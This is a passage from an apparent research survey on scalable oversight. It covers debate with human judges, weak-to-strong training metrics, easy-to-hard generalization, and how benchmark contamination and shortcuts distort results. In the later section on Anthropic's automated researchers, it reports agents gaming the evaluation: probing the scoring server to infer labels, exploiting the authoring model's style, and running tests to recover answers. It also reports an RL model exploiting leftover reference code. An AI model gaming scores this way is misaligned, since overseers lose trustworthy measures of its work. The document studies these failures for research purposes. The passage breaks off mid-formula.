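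Rahman and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for people. Their judges sided with a truthful consultant in 84% of sessions and with an untruthful one in 63%, a difference of 21 percentage points. In debates, they chose the truthful side in 70% of sessions and the untruthful side in 30%, a 40-point difference. The judges' initial opinions, counted the same way, favoured the truth by 23 to 26 points. A consultant therefore gained no more from being truthful than if the judges had ignored the consultant and kept their initial opinions.

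The ASD still requires ground truth, because researchers must know which answer is true before they can assign it. It also assumes that a model instructed to mislead is about as persuasive as one with its own reasons to do so. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that an average can hide rare failures and suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

### Models that outperform the experts

Full sandwiching becomes unreliable once a model outperforms the experts who judge it, as leading models already do on GPQA Diamond. An answer key can replace the experts, but only on questions whose answers are already known.

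One reply is that researchers can keep handicapping the judge, because the gap between judge and model is what matters. If a method lets students supervise a model with an expert's ability, it might also let experts supervise a model equally far above them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures such gaps with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate did best among four oversight games when the gap was held constant, but overseers won less often in all four as the model they oversaw grew stronger.

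*Confirmation bias* points out a weakness in the debate results. The questions stayed equally difficult while the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. But in practice, people will give stronger models harder work.

Gaps of similar size also don't always have similar effects. Kenton and colleagues' judges benefited more from debate when they lacked a passage than when they lacked skill, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a wider gap in problem-solving ability did not make a critic more useful. A handicapped judge also hears arguments that some human expert could explain, but Kenton and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether people could follow and judge the arguments of a superhuman system. In the first study of *Confirmation bias*, some participants recognised a wrong answer because GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, and a more capable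 model might give a false but consistent explanation.

The comparison is more convincing when a method fails. If a method can't help a non-expert use a model's knowledge of contract law, it probably won't help an expert assess reasoning that no person has seen before. A success is harder to generalize from, although a success with judges who lack expertise is more relevant than one that depended on hiding a document from the judge.

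Researchers could test the reply directly by giving the same QuALITY questions to judges with different handicaps. Some would have five minutes to read the story, and others would have plenty of time but no access to it. The researchers could adjust the time limit until both groups had the same unaided accuracy. If only the size of the gap matters, an oversight method should then help both groups equally.

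## How does the choice of tasks change the results of weak-to-strong training?

In weak-to-strong training, a small model supplies the labels instead of people, so researchers can quickly run experiments on any dataset that has an answer key. But results vary so much between datasets that the method can look promising or nearly useless depending on the task.

### Measuring the gap recovered

Researchers need three scores on the same test. The weak score is the accuracy of the supervisor, a small model that has usually learned from correct answers. The student score is the accuracy of a larger model trained on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the accuracy of the same larger model when researchers train it on correct answers instead. The performance gap recovered is

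PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Now suppose the ceiling is only 62%. A student that scores 61% also has a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point error in its score would move the PGR to 0 or 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is about 1.5 points. That is 0.075 of PGR when the gap is 20 points and 0.75 when it is two points, before counting any error in the other two scores. Researchers would need 100 times as many questions to measure PGR equally well on the task with the narrower gap. A saturated dataset is therefore a poor choice if the weak model also scores near the top.

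Errors in the answer key also narrow the gap, just as they shrink the measured gain from an oversight method. If the errors are random, the student's lead over its supervisor shrinks in the same proportion as the gap, so the PGR stays about the same on average but becomes less precise.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) raise the separate objection that a strong model may outperform a trained weak model without any training of its own. Suppose the larger model in the first example already scores 68% without training. Training on weak labels then adds only two points, but the PGR is still 0.5. The student has made only one sixth of the possible improvement from 68%.

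### Three tasks with different results

In its 2023 study, OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task:

- They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged whether a single proposed answer was correct.
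- For chess puzzles, the model read the moves leading up to a position and had to give the best next move.
- For ChatGPT preference data, the model predicted which of two responses a human rater had preferred. OpenAI uses this data to train reward models.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student on PGR | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
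| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls | Intermediate models |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement | Extra unsupervised training |

The language datasets alone suggest that weak supervision works better as models grow, but the chess puzzles suggest that it works worse, and the preference data suggests that it recovers little at any size. Of the three, preference data is the closest to how companies train their models, so its results may be the most relevant, though they are the least encouraging. OpenAI's researchers could not explain why the language datasets and the preference data gave such different results.

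The language figures are medians, and individual datasets varied widely. The best method recovered nearly the whole gap on many datasets, but on a few, larger models did worse even with correct labels. OpenAI replaced the datasets' names with numbers in its charts for confidentiality, so other researchers cannot see which kinds of questions worked well.

The chess results also show that PGR can be positive even when training makes a student worse, because PGR compares the student only with its supervisor. The models had already seen many chess games in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Some strong students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same models with no puzzle training.

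### Each remedy suited one kind of task

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a weak label, even if the label is wrong. The confidence loss also rewards the student for standing by its own answer. The student minimises

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_weak) + α × CE(f, f_own)

Here f is the student's prediction, f_weak is the supervisor's label, and f_own is the student's prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the weight given to the student's own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training with this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly lowered the PGR of smaller students.

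The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". This was reasonable because they had balanced the datasets, which mattered little for most datasets but a great deal for a few. In a real security review, nearly all the code might be safe, and forcing half of it into the "unsafe" category would be a mistake. OpenAI also tried some related losses, which gave poor results on highly unbalanced data.

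For chess, the researchers used the weakest model to train a slightly stronger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped because chess PGR was high when supervisor and student were close in size. The same approach produced only small gains on the language datasets and none on the preference data.

For the preference data, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without telling it which responses the raters had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have contained useful hints. PGR reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they identified using correct answers that a real supervisor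 would not have.

### Answers already present in pretraining

One of the researchers' two main reservations about their results was pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained simple science questions much like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets. The strong model had therefore already been trained on good human answers, and the weak labels may only have had to indicate which task to perform. A model that surpasses every expert may have knowledge that nobody has written down, and this knowledge could be harder to draw out.

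Two findings support this concern. In the OpenAI study, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after full training on correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used no outside labels. Its method looks for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model itself. The method did as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. If a model can reach its ceiling on a task without a supervisor, a high PGR on that task is little evidence that a weak supervisor contributed anything.

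OpenAI's vision experiment avoids part of this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. They used 40,000 labelled images from ImageNet, a large collection of categorized photographs, and tested the result on 10,000 more.

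| Student | Weak score | Student score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did better than AlexNet, so a strong model does not need to have seen the labels in pretraining to outperform its supervisor. ViT-B/8 was the more accurate student but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher, so researchers should report accuracy along with PGR. The experiment provides less evidence about knowledge beyond human reach, since people can label most photographs.

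Even without leaked answers, pretraining seems to matter a great deal. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested students saved at successive points in pretraining, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Supervisors with about one billion parameters labelled preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest students failed to outperform their supervisors, while later ones improved steadily and then levelled off.

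Yao and colleagues also derive this pattern in a simplified mathematical model. It treats pretraining as finding the main direction along which the data varies, and represents the student and the ideal solution as directions in a space with d dimensions. The student's expected squared distance from the ideal after T training steps is at most approximately

k^T × D₀ + (1 − k^T) × D_∞

For training to succeed, pretraining must leave the student at a distance of at most D₀. The factor k is slightly below 1, so the bound moves from D₀ towards a floor, D_∞, as training continues. The floor rises with the square of φ, a limit on the supervisor's systematic bias. In this model, more labels from a biased supervisor cannot take the student below the floor. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels.

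The results of the experiments with Pythia and OLMo depended on pretraining partly because of how the experiments were designed. Yao and colleagues kept each model fixed and trained only a final layer, so the students could not learn new ways to represent the task. They also used only preference data, and they name mathematics and coding as areas for future work.

### Errors that are easy to copy

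OpenAI's other reservation is that human mistakes may be much easier for future models to copy, although larger students in the study copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Future models learn from vast amounts of human writing and become very good at predicting what people will say. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of zero.

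*CritICL* (2026) reports that models in the same family tend to fail in similar ways. A small GPT model may therefore be a poor substitute for a person, whose mistakes could follow different patterns.

OpenAI tested how much the pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters by changing which labels were wrong while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When the errors were random, students could ignore them and became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers built a supervisor whose predictions the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on it. Researchers who simulate a weak supervisor by flipping labels at random will therefore get overly optimistic results.

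In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the weak model thought the proposed answer was correct. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating that sentence. Average PGR dropped from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Human errors are probably harder to predict than this, but the original results clearly depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy.

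### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

Researchers can avoid weak labels by training a model on easy questions with correct answers and testing it on hard ones. Unlike in weak-to-strong training, the model then has no wrong labels to imitate. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that this setup resembles a likely future in which people can still supervise easy work reliably but cannot supervise the hardest work.

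Hase and colleagues applied this approach to four datasets. ARC contains school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The others were GSM8K, the yes-or-no trivia questions in StrategyQA, and high-school and college science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Because they wanted to compare each model with its own untrained performance, they used the supervision gap recovered:

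SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three scores are for hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the scores of models that learned from easy and hard examples, and "untrained" is the score of a model that saw no examples. The main model, Llama-2-70b, usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, often from only eight or ten easy examples in its prompt.

This result might depend on what counts as hard, so Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly weaker models did. Models were less accurate on harder questions under every measure. But the measures often disagreed about which questions were hard, so a split between easy and hard questions based on only one measure may reflect, for example, question length more than expertise.

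Easy training data helped less as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the performance gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy data can still be better when hard data costs more or contains more mistakes. In one test, a model learned more from easy examples with 10% of their labels wrong than from hard examples with 20% wrong.

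The results for chess were less encouraging. OpenAI trained models on puzzles that people find easy, judging difficulty by ratings based on attempts by visitors to a chess website. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

### Judging solutions instead of writing them

Sun and colleagues used MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. With the better of their two training sets, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of a 500-problem test after training on solutions to easy problems, compared with 35.4% after training on all levels. The test included easy problems, so these totals understate the difference on hard problems if hard problems accounted for most of the gap.

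Sun and colleagues expected judging to transfer better than solving, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They trained an evaluator on easy problems to recognise correct steps and final answers. The 34-billion-parameter model then wrote 1,024 solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator's scores helped choose among them. This raised accuracy to 52.5%, compared with 46.0% from taking the most common answer among 256 solutions without an evaluator. The smaller number of attempts may explain a little of the difference.

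The evaluator also served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Some models trained this way, with human supervision only on easy problems, outperformed models trained on correct answers at every difficulty level. Sun and colleagues therefore did not report PGR or SGR. Both measures use the performance of a model trained on the full range of answers as the ceiling, so a student that exceeds it would recover more than 100% of the gap.

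In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) examined a wider range of changes between training and testing. They built 69 pairs of datasets to test whether reward models that learned to judge one kind of response could judge another. One pair used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a test-taker completes a visual pattern. After training on easy puzzles, LLaMA-30B judged 75% of much harder ones correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained to judge Python programs also scored 84% on questions about American history.

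More careful tests showed that such scores can be misleading. Reward models tended to choose responses that resembled ordinary internet text, which were usually the good ones in the simpler datasets. When a prompt prohibited writing in capitals but offered $100 for it, the reward models often failed to choose the response that followed the instruction. Clymer and colleagues put the 15 most difficult pairs into a benchmark. On six of them, even the better techniques did about as well as guessing, or worse.

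GENIES measures the effect of training as (S − Z) / T, where S is the trained model's accuracy, Z is the accuracy of an untrained baseline and T is an estimate of the best accuracy the model could reach. PGR divides by the gap between two scores, so when that gap is narrow, the GENIES measure is much less sensitive to small errors. If T is 80%, a one-point error in S changes the result by about 0.01. But a low value may mean either that training failed or that the task left little room for improvement, so researchers need to report S, Z and T as well.

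### Hard for models or hard for people

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenge the optimistic results. They measured difficulty entirely from the answers of thousands of models, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the formula

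P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Kordi and colleagues sorted six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, using a scale on which a model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

Training helped most on questions about as hard as the ones models trained on. On MMLU-Pro, models that trained on the easiest tenth of questions improved on slightly harder ones, but the benefit quickly disappeared on questions from the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made models worse.

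The two studies disagree partly because they use different definitions of "hard". Human measures of difficulty mostly had little relation to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A set of questions that people call hard will therefore include many that are easy for models, which makes progress from easy to hard questions look simpler than it is.

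Difficulty for models isn't the right measure for every purpose. Supervisors need help with questions that people can't label, and some of those may be easy for models. The questions that are hardest for models probably also include an unusually large number with wrong official answers, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

Kordi and colleagues also compared trained models only with untrained ones. They did not measure the gain from training on questions from the test's own group, because the model would have been tested on its training questions. On ARC, training on any group changed scores very little, which could mean that skills did not transfer or that the models had nothing left to gain. Hase and colleagues' ratio better separates these explanations, if the gap is wide enough to measure.

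### Harder reasoning tasks

A yes-or-no label gives the strong student model very little to imitate. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* that weak-to-strong studies have focused on such simple tasks. They instead trained strong models on the full sequences of actions that weaker models took in interactive tasks. The sequences included failed attempts, arranged so that the strong models could learn from the mistakes, and the strong models' reasoning and decisions improved substantially.

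Copying a weaker model's full reasoning can also make a stronger model worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Before the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on the 2024 problems, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. After being trained to imitate the teacher, the larger model scored about 50%.

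Feng and colleagues obtained a better result by transferring only what the teacher had learned during reinforcement learning. For each response y to a problem x, they calculated

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

Here π_before and π_after are the probabilities the teacher assigned to the response before and after reinforcement learning. A positive Δ means the training made the response more likely. Using Δ as a reward raised the larger model's score from 56.7% to 63.1%. Another student, Qwen3-4B, improved from 72.5% to 77.6%, although it was already far better than the teacher.

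The result shows that a strong model can benefit from a weak model without copying its limitations. It is weaker evidence about unreliable supervision, because the weak model's rewards came from mathematics answers that a program could check. Using the weak model made training cheaper, but it did not have to evaluate work beyond its ability.

Three other studies from 2026 suggest that easy-to-hard results on reasoning tasks depend on details of the task and the model. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods of training on easy planning problems improved performance on harder ones, but ordinary supervised training did not. When the researchers kept the procedure but changed how the problem was represented, the benefit almost disappeared or became negative, a weakness that splitting the tasks by difficulty alone would have missed.

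*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found failures even when the format stayed the same. A model trained with reinforcement learning learned to find an unknown number by working through the structure of a function. It abandoned this strategy on unfamiliar functions and started guessing all the digits at once. A model's score on the training problems therefore doesn't show whether it will keep using a good method on harder ones.

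According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training on worked solutions may also appear not to generalise because researchers stopped training too early, used poor data or chose a weak model. Training strong models on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game improved their results on mathematics, coding and science. Weaker models seemed to copy the long-winded style of the solutions without learning the reasoning.

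### When people can label even the hard items

All these experiments test models on questions whose answers people already know. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. A model trained on third-grade science may do well on a college question because the easy examples prompted it to recall an answer from a textbook.

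*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies three other ways the usual datasets may be too convenient. Truth is often the most noticeable difference between the examples, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test both easy-to-hard training and methods that use no labels.

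Researchers added a remark to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, so that something other than truth would stand out. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

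In another test, Canavan and colleagues compared methods for detecting malicious computer commands. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence of commands as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training avoided this imbalance because it used only a separate set of simple comparisons between numbers. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

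In the last test, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with questions of political opinion, which have no correct answer. Easy-to-hard training and the methods without labels produced about as much confidence on the political questions as on the mathematics. A supervisor who relied on that confidence could not tell which answers reflected knowledge.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they note that it uses confidence losses similar to those in some of the methods that failed. They could detect the failures only because they had correct labels for the test questions. If a company used such a method to look for AI lawbreaking that people would not notice, it would have no such labels, so the failure could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

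## How do leaked answers and shortcuts spoil a hard test?

A model can do well on a hard test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Its training data may have contained the questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. It may also use a shortcut, a pattern in the data that happens to predict the right label. In an experiment on supervision, contamination or shortcuts can make a weak supervisor appear to have guided a strong model when it contributed little.

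### Anthropic's three test sets

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

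Each of the three test sets asks a model to choose between two labels:

| Test set | What the model decides | Training and ordinary test data | Less familiar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two responses is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking mathematics | Whether a solution is right | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 |
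| Checking code | Whether a program is right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The researchers chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak model and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong one. The gap between them was wide, which makes PGR more precise. The weak model did better than chance, so its labels carried some information. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

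The researchers also checked that models could not solve the tasks by recalling pretraining data. In the code set, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not do well by rejecting every solution to a hard problem.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, far more than the two people did, and cost about $18,000.

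In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers applied the two best methods to the other test sets. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's answers before training, which were much poorer on code.

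A method that had scored 0.78 on the original chat data improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, when it was tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then corrects the label using the strong model's preference. On the production data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. The researchers had asked the model only for a letter, A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. They conclude that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of particular models and datasets, though one trial of one method can't settle this.

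### What the agents exploited

On the mathematics set, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It ignored the weak model and told the strong one to accept solutions with that answer. If the most common answer is right for 80% of problems, and each problem has the same number of solutions, this rule is at least 80% accurate because it labels every solution to those problems correctly. Taking the most common answer is a reasonable way to do mathematics, but it doesn't test learning from a weak supervisor.

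The researchers collected the programs in the code set from several models so that a single model's style would not reveal the answer. But an agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Balancing the labels by difficulty did not prevent this. Other agents found the right labels without help from either model by writing tests for the programs and running them.

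The agents also exploited the scoring server. Changing one prediction on a test of n questions raises or lowers PGR by

1 / (n × (ceiling − weak))

With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 points, correcting one answer raises the score by 0.005. An agent that sees the score to three decimal places can therefore change one answer and tell from the new score whether the new answer is right. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. In an extreme case, one agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next round of models.

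Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found such tricks. But agents could submit as often as they liked, so the chat test set worked more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and the transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

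In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also scored well on the less familiar test data, so it did not expose the shortcuts either. This is probably because the problems became harder but the researchers still collected candidate solutions in much the same way. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

### Why a task can look hard and still be easy

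Most existing methods had a PGR of about 0.2 on these test sets. A task can still have a shortcut despite such low scores, because those methods may not have found it. Designers can search for shortcuts by removing something a solver should need and checking whether models still succeed.

One way to check for shortcuts in questions about images is to remove the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models without them still answered 51.2% of questions correctly on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Some questions could be answered from general knowledge, and the wording of others left only one plausible answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Leading models typically kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and often described images they had never received.

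The answer options can give even more away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even on the stricter MMMU-Pro, a model can reach 51% from the answer options alone, compared with 10% for guessing. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B answered every question about volume correctly without images when the options had a fixed layout.

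*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) points out that a model may use legitimate reasoning to answer correctly from only part of a question, so researchers should read how it reached its answer before concluding that the test is flawed. In one flawed item, the model picked the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. After the researchers made the options more alike, it could no longer answer without the question.

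*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a stricter check. Designers train a model on the text of some test questions, without the images, and test it on the others, repeating the process until they have tested it on every question. Any improvement must come from patterns in the text. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, this training raised a small model's score by 17.9 points. Removing the worst questions then cut a trained model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0. On MMMU, the training helped little even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images, so the check can miss questions that models can answer from general knowledge.

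A similar check might have revealed the shortcut in Anthropic's code set. Researchers could have trained a model to predict whether a program was correct from its layout and variable names alone, though they would first have had to think of looking at style.

In weak-to-strong training, a student can also inherit a shortcut from its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives the student's error in a simplified mathematical model, where part of the error comes from noisy labels and part from shortcuts. The shortcut part appears when the mix of examples differs between training and test. If the mix is the same, the test may not reveal that the student has learned the shortcut.

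### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways training can inflate a score. In benchmaxxing, a developer trains on material that resembles a benchmark or tunes a model to its format. In benchleaking, the test questions enter the training data.

The study looked for the first with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. A capable programmer should cope with small changes, such as a rule that filenames must be lowercase. But some changes may have made the tasks harder for anyone. Human scores on both versions would help show whether that explains the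 drop.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to know rules that appear only in the hidden tests of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. During ordinary work, it stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model might guess some conventional rules without having seen the tests. An earlier investigation by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker provides stronger evidence. They changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model still followed the old rule.

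The study found the clearest leaks in base models, which have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

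| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA main set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced a spelling mistake in one of the HumanEval problems. The GPQA figure matters most for supervision, because if a model that had memorised answers advised non-experts on GPQA, the experiment would partly test whether it could persuade them of those answers.

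A reproduction rate of zero does not prove that a benchmark stayed out of the training data, because a model may have memorized a question without reproducing it. Matches can also occur without a leak. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can produce the other.

The study then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The adjusted score is a lower bound and can be far below a model's real ability. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but marking 80.1% of the questions wrong had capped the possible score at 19.9%. ERNIE answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly, and on HumanEval it solved all six that remained.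 It may have memorised some of the remaining questions too, but its accuracy on them is a better guide to ability than the adjusted score.

### Answers within reach during the test

A model with no memory of a test may still find the answers while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three degrees of this problem for agents that can search the web. A search may return pages that identify the benchmark, contain the question, or give the answer. Human supervisors who search the web could find the same pages.

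Coding agents often work in folders that still contain the solution. In one early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), the model exploited leftover reference code in 12.3% of all attempts on one group of tasks and in 42.8% of those that earned a reward. It recovered the code from copies of the source and from installation files. Researchers who looked only at the overall rate would have underestimated the effect on the score.

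### Private, fresh and altered questions

Keeping a test private makes it harder for the questions to enter training data, though Akhtar and colleagues found that it does not measurably slow saturation. Privacy does not protect the labels if agents can query the scores repeatedly, as Anthropic's agents did, and it makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its checks for leaks, any hidden requirements that its tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset. Ganhotra's example is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026.

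Designers can publish the tasks and keep only a small part secret. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how coding agents use memory across sessions, generates random strings after its designers fix the public files. An agent needs these strings to succeed, so memorising the public files is not enough. This would not work for a chemistry question, because its answer is a fact that cannot change with each test.

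Questions written after a model's training data ends provide stronger protection. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. It describes a steady supply of new, checkable questions as the only lasting solution. This would be expensive for supervision research because each new set also needs a human baseline. At the rates Rein and colleagues paid for GPQA, having three non-experts try each of 100 questions for 37 minutes would cost roughly $17,600, not including the cost of writing and checking the questions.

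Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combines the options from several questions into one pool, so a model has more answers to rule out. The best model listed, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 88.7% to 81.2% on GPQA and from 95.5% to 92.3% on QuALITY. Gemma 4 26B fell much further on QuALITY, from 86.3% to 74.6%, so the new format also separated the models better.

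These drops alone do not show contamination, because a longer list of options also makes guessing harder. The new format would change the task for people too, so the old human baselines no longer apply. The ordinary QuALITY score of 95.5% is still informative because it is slightly above the 93.5% that people scored when they could read the whole passage, although the study may have used a different selection of questions.

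### Held-out domains

Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend that agents work on several datasets at once and that researchers test the resulting methods on entirely new ones. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied this advice to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Agents looked for training methods that would reduce each behaviour in small models. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated

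closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

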